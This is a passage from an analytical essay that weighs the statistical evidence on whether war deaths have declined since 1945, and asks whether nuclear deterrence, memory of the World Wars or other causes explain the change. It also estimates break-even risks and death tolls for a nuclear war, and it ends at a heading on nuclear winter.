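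Moving the break from 1945 to 1950 makes the evidence for a decline much stronger. The Chinese civil war resumed in 1946 and the Korean War began in 1950, so both count as part of the earlier, more violent period. The eight largest wars relative to population then all fall before the break, and many of the tests reject the hypothesis of no change at the 5 per cent level, some at the 1 per cent level. But the later date fits the nuclear argument less well, because two of the biggest wars since 1945 began after the United States had the bomb.

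Van Weezel later used data on 570 wars between 1816 and 2007 to test every year from 1859 to 1970 as a possible turning point. For each year he estimated the probability that large wars had become a smaller share of all wars, and treated anything above 66 per cent as a likely decline. The average probability never exceeded 37 per cent when he measured wars by absolute death tolls. After he divided deaths by world population, it passed 66 per cent in 1940, stayed above that level, and was highest for 1947.

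Van Weezel's 37 per cent is probably too low. He averaged over nine minimum sizes, one of which was 1,000 deaths. Every war in the data has at least 1,000 deaths, so the probability of a decline at that size has to be zero. Leaving it out raises the average to about 42 per cent. He also compared the earlier wars with all the wars, rather than with the later ones alone, which makes any difference look smaller. Even so, his absolute figures would not be good evidence of a decline.

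#### The newest test

*After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat and colleagues, is the most recent formal test of the decline, and was still a working paper in March 2023. It uses the 252 conventional wars in Project Mars, which were fought between 1800 and 2011 with organised armies and recognisable front lines. Up to 1950, an average of 1.34 of these wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 would be expected in the next 61 years, but only 49 began. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than one in 10,000.

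The evidence weakens as the wars get bigger.

| Soldiers killed | Wars begun 1800–1950 | Expected 1951–2011 if nothing changed | Actual 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 500 (all wars) | 203 | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 (the larger half) | about 98 | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

If wars in the larger half had continued at their earlier rate, the chance of 28 or fewer would be just over 3 per cent. The number of wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed is exactly what would be expected at the earlier rate. The World Wars were far larger than that, and these figures can't show whether wars on their scale have become rarer.

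Dividing deaths by world population gives significant results for much bigger wars too, up to about 2.7 soldiers killed per 100,000 people, or over 200,000 deaths today. Spagat and colleagues also estimated the probability of a decline directly. They started by assuming that the old rate still applied, then revised it using data from the later wars. For wars of all sizes, the probability that the rate had fallen was 91 per cent when they started from the rate for 1800–1950, and 79 per cent when they used the rate for 1900–1950.

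The second number is lower because most of the fall happened before the nuclear era. About 1.5 conventional wars began each year in the nineteenth century, compared with 1.04 a year from 1900 to 1950 and 0.8 a year after that.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Wars | Size of war | Date of change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 large conflicts over 2,000 years | Adjusted for world population | None tested | No trend |
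| Clauset | 95 between states | Absolute | 1940, fixed | Could be chance |
| Braumoeller | Between states | Absolute and relative to population | Second World War, fixed | No good evidence of decline |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 between states | Absolute | Searched for | Change around 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues | All types | Both | Searched for | Several changes, including around 1950 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | 574, including civil wars | Relative to population | 1945 and 1950, fixed | Decline from 1950 |
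| van Weezel | 570, including civil wars | Both | Searched for | Decline from 1947, only relative to population |
| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional wars | Both | 1950, fixed | Fewer wars, unclear for the largest |

Several of these tests can't detect a fall in the number of wars. Van Weezel measured the share of wars that are large, which would stay the same if wars of every size became half as common. Clauset's simulated histories start wars in the same years as the real ones, so they already include any fall in the number of wars. In the Project Mars data, the fall is mostly in frequency. The typical conventional war after 1950 killed more soldiers, in absolute numbers, than the typical earlier one.

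Whether there is such a fall depends on the database. Correlates of War has no wars between states in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, and none involving China before 1884, so it omits the Opium Wars. It shows wars beginning half as often in the nineteenth century as later, whereas Project Mars shows them beginning almost twice as often in that century as after 1950. Project Mars is the better guide to how common war was because it doesn't require Britain or France to have recognised both sides, though it leaves out purely guerrilla wars.

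Adding civil wars gives researchers a larger sample, but it can also create an apparent decline. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared wars between states with civil wars fought from 1946 to 2008. It found that wars become very large mainly because the fighting intensifies, not because it starts out intense or lasts long. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they are very large, which limits their size. If the proportion of civil wars grows, giant wars will become a smaller share of all wars even if wars between states are as dangerous as ever.

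Dividing deaths by population matters most for Spagat and van Weezel, whose evidence for a decline depends on it. They get very different results with absolute deaths, so their findings don't contradict those of Clauset, who tested only absolute deaths.

Researchers also disagree about whether war sizes follow a power law. *Is War Less Deadly?* notes that other heavy-tailed curves fit the data about as well, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithms of war sizes follow a bell curve. A lognormal distribution has a finite average, so ordinary statistical methods work better with it. The choice of curve makes little difference for wars of the sizes seen since 1945, but the curves diverge for wars ten or a hundred times larger, and no recent war has been large enough to show which is right.

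The assumption that wars are unrelated is another simplification. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) found that the gaps between conflicts within the same pair of states from 1816 to 2014 also follow a power law. This implies that, on average, the longer two states have been at peace, the less likely they are to fight in any given year. New wars can still look random for the world as a whole, because the total combines many different pairs. But eighty years without war between two particular rivals may be stronger evidence about their future than a worldwide model allows for.

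### How much can eighty years show?

Failing to reject the hypothesis of no change doesn't show that nothing changed, because a test may have too few wars to detect a real difference. Spagat and colleagues calculated that their own test would have less than an even chance of detecting a real fall of 30 per cent in how often the larger half of conventional wars begin. Even if the test covered all wars, it would usually miss a fall of 10 or 20 per cent.

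Tests of the power-law exponent are no better at detecting a change. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly (α − 1) ÷ √n, where α is the exponent and n is the number of wars. Only about 17 wars between states since 1945 are large enough for the power law to apply, so with an exponent of 1.53 the standard error is about 0.13. Any estimate between 1.28 and 1.78 would count as consistent with no change. But if the true exponent had risen to 1.78, a war the size of the Second World War would be one-seventh as likely, and the test would miss the change about half the time. Clauset's conclusion that there was no dramatic change is therefore too strong for the largest wars.

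Two World Wars began in the 130 years from 1816 to 1945, or one every 65 years on average. If they begin at random at that rate, the chance of going 80 years without one is e^(−80/65), or 29 per cent. This rough calculation does not require a power law.

| Risk of a World War since 1945, compared with before | Chance of none from 1946 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Doubled | 9% |
| Unchanged | 29% |
| Halved | 54% |
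| Cut to a tenth | 88% |
| Zero | 100% |

Someone who began by thinking "unchanged" and "halved" equally likely should now think "halved" about twice as likely as "unchanged". This is weak evidence, and a baseline of two wars is very uncertain. Counting the Napoleonic Wars as a third World War and starting in 1800 would lower the 29 per cent to about 19.

The absence of a World War since 1945 is better evidence against a doubling of the risk. At the old rate, the chance of going without one would not fall to 5 per cent until about 2140, close to the end of Clauset's range.

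## Did nuclear weapons cause the fall?

Nuclear weapons are only one of several possible causes of the fall in war deaths since 1945, if the fall is more than chance. They probably made a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union less likely. There is much less evidence that they reduced the civil, proxy and regional wars that account for nearly all battle deaths since 1945.

### Rhodes's graph

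In a 2015 speech about the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, which includes sites where Americans built the first atomic bombs, the historian Richard Rhodes asked his audience to imagine a graph of annual war deaths that rises to about 15 million in 1943, drops as the war ends, and stays at about one million after 1948. Those figures equal about 650 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide in 1943, 40 in 1950 and 14 in 2015.

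These numbers are reasonable if they include deaths from hunger, disease and massacres. White's estimate of 66 million deaths in the Second World War averages 9.4 million a year, so 15 million in one of the worst years is plausible. The figure of a million a year since then is several times the number of recorded battle deaths.

Rhodes argued that when no court can settle a violent conflict, people escalate as far as they must to win. He said nuclear weapons changed this because full escalation would destroy both sides. He asked whether anyone doubted that the United States and the Soviet Union would have gone to war if they had not feared nuclear retaliation.

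Doyle (2015), who had worked at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory for almost 17 years, replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a rhetorical question is not evidence of a cause. His objection applies most clearly to the steep part of the graph, because war deaths also fell after 1918, before nuclear weapons existed.

Even so, preventing a single war after 1945 would have made a large difference. A war that killed 66 million people at some point between 1946 and 2025 would have added about 16 deaths per 100,000 people a year to the average for those eighty years. The actual average was about 5, based on the Pentagon's figures, extended to 2025. Rhodes could therefore be right about the importance of nuclear weapons even if they had no effect on any war that took place.

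### How nuclear deterrence works

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz first attributed the peace between the superpowers to *bipolarity*, the concentration of power in two states. In 1981 he put more weight on nuclear weapons and argued that their spread to more countries might make the world more stable. In *The Long Peace* (1987), the historian John Lewis Gaddis argued that fear of nuclear war made both superpowers settle crises before they escalated.

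*The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Jervis, 1988) explains the mechanism through three differences between nuclear and conventional weapons: nuclear weapons would destroy more, they would destroy both sides, and they could do it faster.

A ruinous war can still be worth fighting if the alternative is worse. Britain and France came out of the Second World War worse off than they went in, but better off than if they had given in to Hitler. But an all-out nuclear war would destroy both sides, leaving each worse off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid it.

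The speed of nuclear destruction matters because a government losing a conventional war can usually negotiate before the damage becomes unbearable, while in a nuclear war it might have only hours to do so.

Nuclear weapons can deter a limited attack even though a threat to commit national suicide over a small dispute is hard to believe. A crisis can get out of control through an accident or a misunderstood order, so even a limited attack carries some risk of nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". When an American U-2 spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union through a navigational error during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy remarked that there was always someone "who doesn't get the word".

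### Were the World Wars frightening enough?

In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argues that the great powers would have kept the peace without the bomb because the prospect of another Second World War was already terrifying. He compares nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and another world war without nuclear weapons to jumping from the fifth. The higher jump may be more frightening, he writes, but anyone who is reasonably happy with life will avoid both.

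One objection is that the First World War was also terrible but did not prevent the Second. Mueller answers that Germany, Japan and Italy wanted more territory, whereas after 1945 the only states able to start a world war were the two main winners, which were both fairly satisfied with what they had. Soviet leaders wanted communism to spread, but preferred revolution and subversion to attacking a major power directly.

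He also doubts that it took a nuclear threat to keep the Soviet Union out of Western Europe. Even after a successful invasion, the Soviets would have faced a long war against the United States and its industry. Stalin knew what that industry could produce, since the United States had sent his country 409,526 trucks and 1,966 locomotives during World War II.

Jervis agrees that the superpowers had little to gain from war, but thinks Mueller underestimates the temptation of a quick victory. Germany defeated its neighbours quickly in 1939–40, as Israel did in 1967. Without nuclear weapons, each side would have kept looking for a way to win before the other could mobilise, and eventually one side might have thought it had found one.

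A calculation with invented numbers shows where they disagree. Suppose a government values a quick victory at 100 points and expects to lose 1,000 points in a long war. In the last column, the attack also carries a 1 per cent risk of a nuclear war, in which the government would lose 10,000 points.

| Chance that the war will be long | Expected result without nuclear weapons | With a 1% risk of nuclear war |
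|---|---|---|
| 30% | −230 | about −330 |
| 5% | +45 | about −55 |

If leaders expect a long war, as Mueller thinks they did, they won't attack, even without nuclear weapons. But if they are confident of a quick victory, the small risk of nuclear war deters them.

Jervis has the better argument, because governments have often been overconfident about quick victories. But his argument shows only that nuclear weapons made a superpower war less likely, not that one would have happened without them. Doyle cites evidence from Soviet military archives that Moscow never intended to invade Western Europe. This makes a deliberate attack seem less likely, but Jervis points out that two states can still go to war out of fear of each other, even when both want to keep what they have.

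Mueller's position is also less extreme than his title suggests. He accepts that nuclear weapons could help if a reckless leader took over a major power or an exceptional crisis broke out in central Europe, and calls them "extra insurance against unlikely calamity".

### Other explanations for the peace

Several other developments after 1945 could have reduced war. Mueller (2020) disputes two theories that credit the United States. In one, American military power protected other countries and kept order. In the other, the United States kept the peace by building institutions and spreading norms, economic development and democracy. Doyle adds regional alliances, economic interdependence and European integration to the possible causes.

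These explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | How it would prevent war | What we should see | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence | Makes an attack potentially suicidal | Few large wars between nuclear-armed states | Well, but there are few such pairs |
| Memory of the World Wars | Leaders fear any long great-power war | Peace among developed countries, with or without the bomb | Well since 1945, poorly for the 1930s |
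| American dominance | The United States protects allies and restrains them | Peace among its allies, more war elsewhere | Well for Western Europe, but American troops fought in two of the deadliest wars |
| Alliances | An attack on one member brings in the others | Attacks mainly on states outside alliances | Well for NATO, which is also a nuclear alliance |
| Trade | War would destroy valuable business | Less war between close trading partners | Poorly for the superpowers, which traded little |
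| Democracy | Elected governments avoid fighting each other | Peace between democracies | Well for Western Europe, but not for the superpowers |
| Norm against conquest | Other states refuse to accept annexations | Fewer conquests everywhere, but no fewer civil wars | Fairly well, with exceptions such as Russia's annexations in Ukraine |

No single cause explains all the major cases of peace. France and West Germany had every reason in the table to avoid fighting each other except mutual nuclear deterrence, since West Germany had no bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other, were not both democracies and were not allies. The main candidates for explaining their peace are nuclear weapons, memory of the World Wars and satisfaction with the status quo. South American countries have fought hardly any wars against each other since 1945, although none of them has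 nuclear weapons.

The explanations also overlap. NATO might have deterred an attack because it combined many armies, because it committed the United States to defending Europe, or because the United States had nuclear weapons. Since all three were true from NATO's founding in 1949, the record of peace in Europe can't show how much each contributed.

### Does the timing fit?

The United States had nuclear weapons from 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The Korean War began ten months later and raised the rate of battle deaths to its highest level since 1945. Mueller points out that Stalin at least accepted North Korea's attack despite a vast American lead in atomic weapons.

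The Soviet arsenal was still tiny in 1950, and neither side could yet destroy the other. Defenders of deterrence can fairly point this out, but it makes 1945 a poor date for the start of the nuclear peace. If mutual destruction became possible around 1960, it cannot explain the earlier fall from the Korean peak, and it did not stop the Vietnam War from driving the rate back up.

The claims that nuclear threats ended particular crises also do not hold up well. President Eisenhower believed that his threat brought China to serious talks in Korea in 1953, and President Truman believed that another drove Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946. Mueller reports that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, later re-examined both episodes and found that neither threat was communicated clearly. Bundy also found, according to Mueller, that Stalin's death mattered more in Korea and the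 Iranian government's manoeuvring mattered more in Iran.

Nuclear deterrence has a more basic problem as an explanation for the decline since 1950. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a major direct war in 1950, 1970 and 1985, so the absence of such a war can't explain why the death rate was lower in one of those years than in another. It could explain only why the whole period was less deadly than the World Wars.

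The later falls followed the end of the Vietnam War, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the ceasefire between Iran and Iraq. The Vietnamese and Afghan rebels had no nuclear weapons, and neither did Iran or Iraq, so the two sides in each war did not threaten each other with nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons may have affected how far the superpowers went in helping their clients, but they did not stop the wars from starting.

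Changes in the size of nuclear arsenals don't support the idea that more nuclear weapons meant fewer war deaths. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, when the war between Iran and Iraq was killing tens of thousands of people a year. Nuclear states have since cut that number by more than 80 per cent, and battle deaths fell during much of that reduction. This is weak evidence against deterrence, since a few hundred warheads may deter as well as tens of thousands.

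### Did nuclear weapons move deaths to smaller wars?

In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what is now called the *stability–instability paradox*. If two nuclear-armed states are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, they can fight smaller wars more safely. A state that would otherwise fear a massive counterattack may even feel freer to cause trouble, because its opponent is afraid to escalate.

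The paradox depends on how sure the two states are that a limited war will stay limited. Jervis objected in 1984 that a state starting such a war can't be certain of this. If a border clash carries a noticeable risk of nuclear war, both sides have a reason to avoid even the clash.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, combined the two arguments in a 2015 model, summarised in *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021). In the model, using more conventional force makes a state more likely to win if the war stays limited, but also makes nuclear escalation more likely. Suppose Pakistan cares more about Kashmir than India does, while India has the stronger army. Without nuclear weapons, India could answer a small Pakistani attack with a large invasion. With them, the invasion might lead to nuclear war, so India holds back and Pakistan can risk the small attack.

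Under the paradox, nuclear weapons could make wars smaller but more frequent. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) presents a formal model of how the opposite could happen. It assumes that a longer conventional war allows more time for an accidental nuclear exchange, which gives states a reason to build larger conventional forces and finish their wars quickly. In the model, the nuclear era has fewer wars, but those that occur may be more aggressive and decisive.

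#### Proxy wars

Instead of fighting each other directly, the superpowers could send weapons, advisers or their own troops to fight the other's allies. If nuclear weapons encouraged this, they may have shifted some deaths from Europe to Asia, Africa and Latin America.

*Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) gives the best statistical support for this idea. Atwell and Logan added a measure of indirect conflict to existing data on wars and found that two nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. They suggest that earlier studies got mixed results partly because they overlooked this kind of conflict.

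The result is plausible, but it doesn't prove that nuclear weapons caused proxy wars. Nuclear-armed states are often powerful countries with worldwide interests, and such countries compete indirectly with or without nuclear weapons. In the 1930s, for example, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union all intervened in Spain. Indirect conflict also doesn't have to kill many people. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, a podcast episode about the study, includes covert action and cyber operations alongside proxy wars.

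Vietnam and Afghanistan together account for about 2.7 million battle deaths in PRIO's data. If nuclear weapons had caused all of those deaths, which is far more than anyone has shown, they would have added about 0.7 deaths per 100,000 people a year to the average since 1946. Another Second World War would have added 16. So the paradox would cancel out the benefit of nuclear weapons only if they did little to prevent a world war. Including deaths from hunger and disease would raise the 0.7 figure, but probably not to 16.

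### What regression studies can show

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of nuclear weapons by comparing pairs of countries. Each observation is one pair in one year, or a *pair-year*. They then use regression to estimate whether pairs in which both countries have nuclear weapons fight less often, after allowing for other differences such as distance, alliances and military strength.

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war drop sharply when both countries have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars become more likely when only one does. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) gives the raw numbers behind the first result.

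| | Pair-years without war | Pair-years with war |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries have nuclear weapons | 805 | 0 |
| All other pairs | 454,752 | 62 |

The absence of wars in 805 pair-years is weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war. At the rate for all other pairs, only 0.11 wars would be expected, so the chance of seeing none would be about 90 per cent even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

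The absence of wars between nuclear pairs also creates a statistical problem. A standard regression estimates how much lower their risk of war is, but with no wars in the group, the best-fitting answer is infinitely lower. Software may then return an enormous number instead. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, report that earlier work implied that nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. In their own analysis, the difference was not statistically significant.

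Beiser-McGrath shows that one common correction, which in effect adds half an observation to each cell of the table, reverses the result. Nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 pair-years, and their risk appears to be about 4.5 times higher than that of other pairs. (He gives a factor of six, using rounded rates.) Another method still estimates a lower risk for nuclear pairs. The data therefore contain very little information about whether nuclear weapons cause war or prevent it, because the answer depends on which correction is used.

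#### Choosing the right comparison

Most of the other pairs are countries that would never fight. Bailo and Goldsmith give Tanzania and Turkey as an example. Nuclear-armed states are unusually likely to have serious rivals, so the ordinary rate of 0.14 wars per 1,000 pair-years is probably too low a baseline for them. The next table shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of baseline.

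| Wars per 1,000 pair-years without nuclear weapons | Expected in 805 pair-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14, as for all other pairs | 0.11 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 5 | 4 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.03% |

With a baseline of 5 or 10 wars per 1,000 pair-years, the absence of war would be strong evidence for deterrence, but many nuclear pairs aren't rivals. Of the 44 pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 had no military conflict between 1954 and 2010, including Britain and France. The five pairs with the most conflict contributed only 193 pair-years. At a rate of 5 per 1,000, one would expect about one war among them, with a 38 per cent chance of none.

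One of those five pairs is India and Pakistan, whose 1999 fighting near Kargil in Kashmir killed over 1,000 people, enough to count as a war. Adding one war to the nuclear row of Rauchhaus's table would give those pairs about nine times the war rate of all others. Wars between any two states are so rare that nuclear pairs would have to go some 22,000 pair-years without one before chance became an unlikely explanation. The nine states that now have nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, so that would take about 600 years.

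#### Smaller conflicts

Smaller conflicts are more common and therefore easier to study, but the results still differ.

| Study | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchhaus | Pairs of states | Fewer wars if both have nuclear weapons, but more risk-taking in lesser disputes |
| Bell and Miller | Pairs of states, allowing for earlier conflict | Nuclear pairs no more prone to conflict; more low-level conflict, but not more war, if only one state is armed |
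| Beardsley and Asal | International crises, 1945–2000 | Less violence against nuclear-armed states, but about as many crises |
| Suh | Bell and Miller's evidence, with other methods | Nuclear-armed states less often targeted; no robust sign that they become bolder |
| Bailo and Goldsmith | Three rival pairs before and after both had the bomb | More conflict than expected in one pair |

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, support a limited form of deterrence, in which opponents still confront nuclear-armed states but use less force against them. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, also finds that nuclear weapons protect the states that own them. He criticises Bell and Miller for treating very different pairs of countries as comparable. Bell and Miller had attributed the additional low-level conflict to states expanding their interests after they acquire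 the bomb.

Bailo and Goldsmith used a different method, *synthetic control*. They compared each rivalry with a weighted combination of other quarrelsome pairs of states, rather than with every pair in the world. They chose the weights so that the combination's conflict level matched the rivalry's before both rivals had nuclear weapons. Any gap that opened afterwards could be an effect of the weapons. They measured conflict on a scale from 0 to 6 that combined how hostile the states were with how many people they killed.

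India and Pakistan had more conflict after 1990 than their artificial twin, as the paradox predicts. China and India did not have more conflict than their twin after India acquired the bomb in 1988, nor did the United States and North Korea after 2006. The method is sensible, but it depends on having suitable countries to build the twin from. India and Pakistan's relations may have worsened around 1990 for reasons the twin could not reproduce, especially the uprising in Kashmir.

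On balance, the regressions give moderate support to the claim that states use less force against nuclear-armed opponents. They can't show how many deaths this prevented worldwide, and they provide almost no evidence about the risk of another world war.

### Ukraine and Kashmir

Nuclear weapons evidently don't keep their owners out of wars. Uppsala University's announcement names four of the eight conflicts between states in 2025, and all four involved at least one nuclear-armed state: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Israel and Syria, and India and Pakistan.

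Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits deterrence theory in one respect. The United States and its European allies sent weapons but did not send their armies to fight. President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. Russia has not launched an open military campaign against the NATO countries that supply Ukraine, although their weapons have helped kill many thousands of Russian soldiers.

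Ukraine had no such protection, because it had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and was not a NATO member. Russia's arsenal may have made the invasion easier by discouraging others from intervening, and the war that followed was the world's deadliest in 2025. *Nuclear Opportunism* uses the conflicts of 2025 to argue that nuclear weapons now make it safer to wage intense conventional war, including wars in which nuclear-armed states back others.

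Russia's nuclear weapons also failed to prevent an attack on Russian territory. Ukrainian troops crossed the border into the Kursk region in August 2024 and held part of it for months without a nuclear response. Jervis had noted a similar case from 1973, when Syria nearly drove nuclear-armed Israel off the Golan Heights.

Mueller's theory could also explain NATO's restraint, because even a conventional war with Russia would be terrible enough to avoid. Biden's words fit either explanation. But Russia's decision to invade is evidence against relying on the memory of past wars to prevent new ones. Its leaders knew what the Second World War had cost their country, expected a quick victory, and attacked anyway. This is the kind of miscalculation Jervis worried about, although Ukraine was a much weaker opponent than NATO.

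The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a more direct test, since both have nuclear weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan. The two countries attacked each other with aircraft, missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

India and Pakistan fought much deadlier wars before either had nuclear weapons. Correlates of War records about 7,000 soldiers' deaths in the 1965 war and 11,000 in the 1971 war. The Kargil war killed over 1,000 people in 1999, and estimates of deaths in the 2025 conflict are far lower still. One would expect this if nuclear weapons prevented large wars between the two countries. But they also fought no major war from 1972 to 1989, when Pakistan did not yet have a deterrent.

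Crises have not become rare. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists Kargil and five further military crises from 2001 to 2025, and finds that India used increasing force in the last three. It also credits nuclear deterrence with helping to prevent full-scale war since 1998. Both findings fit the paradox, but governments that succeed at a higher level of violence may be encouraged to go further next time.

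Researchers still disagree about the role of nuclear weapons in the Kargil war after a quarter of a century of study. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, argues that nuclear deterrence best explains why the fighting stayed limited. *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, rejects the usual view that the bomb encouraged Pakistan to start the war.

India's restraint is just as hard to explain. Its troops avoided crossing the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India's army chief at the time said this was because political leaders wanted international support. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly instead attributed the restraint mainly to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, partly because he thought world opinion could not have outweighed public anger in India. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence can't settle the question.

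Counts of deaths in battles between the Indian and Pakistani armies also leave out the insurgency in Indian-controlled Kashmir, which has killed tens of thousands of people since the late 1980s. Pakistan has supported insurgent groups, so some of the violence may have shifted from open war to insurgency. But the uprising also had local causes, including anger over a rigged election in 1987, so nuclear weapons can't explain all of the violence.

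### Non-use is a separate question

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945 to a *nuclear taboo*, a widely shared belief that using them is morally unacceptable. Deterrence alone does not easily explain why the United States did not use them against enemies that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as in Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War.

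Practical considerations may also explain the restraint. American leaders had to consider how the Soviet Union or China might react, and they did not want to set a precedent for others. Conventional weapons could also destroy most of the important targets. These reasons probably worked together with the taboo, and we can't tell from the record of restraint which was decisive.

Conventional wars continued despite this restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, but those wars still killed more than three million people in battle. A strong taboo may make nuclear weapons less useful for preventing such wars. North Vietnam had little reason to fear the bomb if it was confident that the United States would not use it. Argentina presumably judged that Britain would not use nuclear weapons when it invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982.

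## How should a nuclear war that has not happened be counted?

No nuclear war has happened since 1945, so the curve of war deaths would look the same whether the risk of one had been tiny or enormous. Doyle made this objection to Rhodes's graph, writing that it left out the deaths that could come just after the latest year shown. He warned that a nuclear war might kill 300 million people in a day, and 2 billion within a year or two as food production collapsed. At the world population of 2015, when Doyle was writing, 300 million deaths would be about 4,000 per 100,000 people, ten times the average annual rate in the Second World War.

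Scouras weighs the low death rate against the risk people accept in exchange for it. If nuclear weapons prevent large conventional wars, abolishing them could lead to more deaths. Keeping them, however, means accepting some chance of a war that could kill more people than all earlier wars combined. The benefit is hard to get without the danger because deterrence depends on the risk of escalation. Even a small annual risk adds up if it never declines. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 39 per cent over a century and 92 per cent over five centuries.

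### The break-even probability

One way to count a war that has not happened is to multiply its death toll by its probability:

> expected annual death rate = (annual probability × deaths in the war ÷ world population) × 100,000

A 1 per cent annual chance of a war that kills 300 million people amounts to 3 million expected deaths a year, or 37 per 100,000 people in today's population of 8.2 billion. That is twelve times the rate of recorded war deaths in 2025. The expected figure is an average over many possible futures, and in most years nobody would die in a nuclear war.

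In *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, Baum (2018) suggests that such numbers should be central to decisions about disarmament, because those decisions trade one risk against another. Comparing the risks also requires an estimate of the deaths that nuclear weapons prevent.

Suppose that without them the world would have the average war-death rate of 1900–1945. Spread over those 46 years and an average population of just under 2 billion, the *Nuclear Posture Review*'s 80 to 100 million deaths in the two World Wars come to roughly 90 to 110 per 100,000 people a year. The same rate today would mean 7.4 to 9.0 million deaths a year. Nuclear weapons would then cost more lives than they save if the annual probability of nuclear war were above this level:

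> break-even probability = deaths prevented each year ÷ deaths in a nuclear war

For a war that kills 5 billion people, the break-even annual probability is 0.15 to 0.18 per cent, or one such war every 550 to 680 years. For a war that kills 300 million, it is 2.5 to 3 per cent, or one every 33 to 40 years.

| Deaths in the nuclear war | Break-even if the weapons prevent 7.4–9.0 million deaths a year | Break-even if they prevent 0.8 million |
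|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 15–18% | 1.6% |
| 300 million | 2.5–3.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 billion | 0.4–0.5% | 0.04% |
| 5 billion | 0.15–0.18% | 0.02% |

The assumptions in the middle column favor nuclear weapons. They are that one of the deadliest periods on record would have continued indefinitely without the weapons, and that the weapons alone ended it. The column also omits the deaths that wars still cause. Counting them would lower the gain by up to a fifth if deaths from hunger and disease are included. In the last column, the weapons prevent only one war every eighty years, with 66 million deaths, as in the Second World War. The break-even probability is then about a tenth as high.

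### How many people would die?

American officials began estimating deaths in a nuclear war in the late 1940s, and Burr (2023) describes the estimates since declassified. In a 1958 report, a subcommittee of the National Security Council estimated that a Soviet attack on the United States with 553 nuclear weapons would kill 50 million Americans. The American counterattack would hit every city of more than 25,000 people in the communist bloc and kill 196 million people there within thirty days. The combined toll would have been about 8 per cent of the world's population at the time.

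Estimates from 1961 of the deaths from a full American nuclear attack differ by almost a factor of three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, put the deaths at 212 million. According to the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, they also gave the White House an estimate of roughly 600 million. The document Ellsberg described has not yet been found in the archives.

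Some of these figures were known to be too low when they were produced. A 1969 study for arms-control talks counted only deaths from blast and acknowledged that this underestimated the toll, because radiation and mass fires would kill many more people. Hardly any official estimates from the 1980s or later are public.

Estimates of direct deaths depend heavily on which targets the attackers choose. Rethink Priorities' *How many people would be killed* (2019) assumes that the United States and Russia would aim first at each other's nuclear forces and might attack cities later, as the war escalated. It estimates 51 million direct deaths, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 75 million. More pessimistic assumptions about attacks on cities raise the estimate to 88 million.

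Famine could kill far more people than the explosions. Soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out and it would block sunlight for years. In 2022, a team of climate and crop modellers estimated how many people would be without food at the end of the second year after the war.

| War | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
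| India and Pakistan, large | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The widely quoted figure of 5 billion deaths comes from the last row. Direct deaths in that row are seven times Rethink Priorities' estimate because the scenario assumes that all 4,400 weapons hit urban areas.

The number of people without food also depends on how survivors behave. The modellers assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half of the crops now fed to animals. If people instead ate all of those crops, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the large war between India and Pakistan. Such cooperation is unlikely, but some trade and sharing would probably continue.

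#### The dispute over nuclear winter

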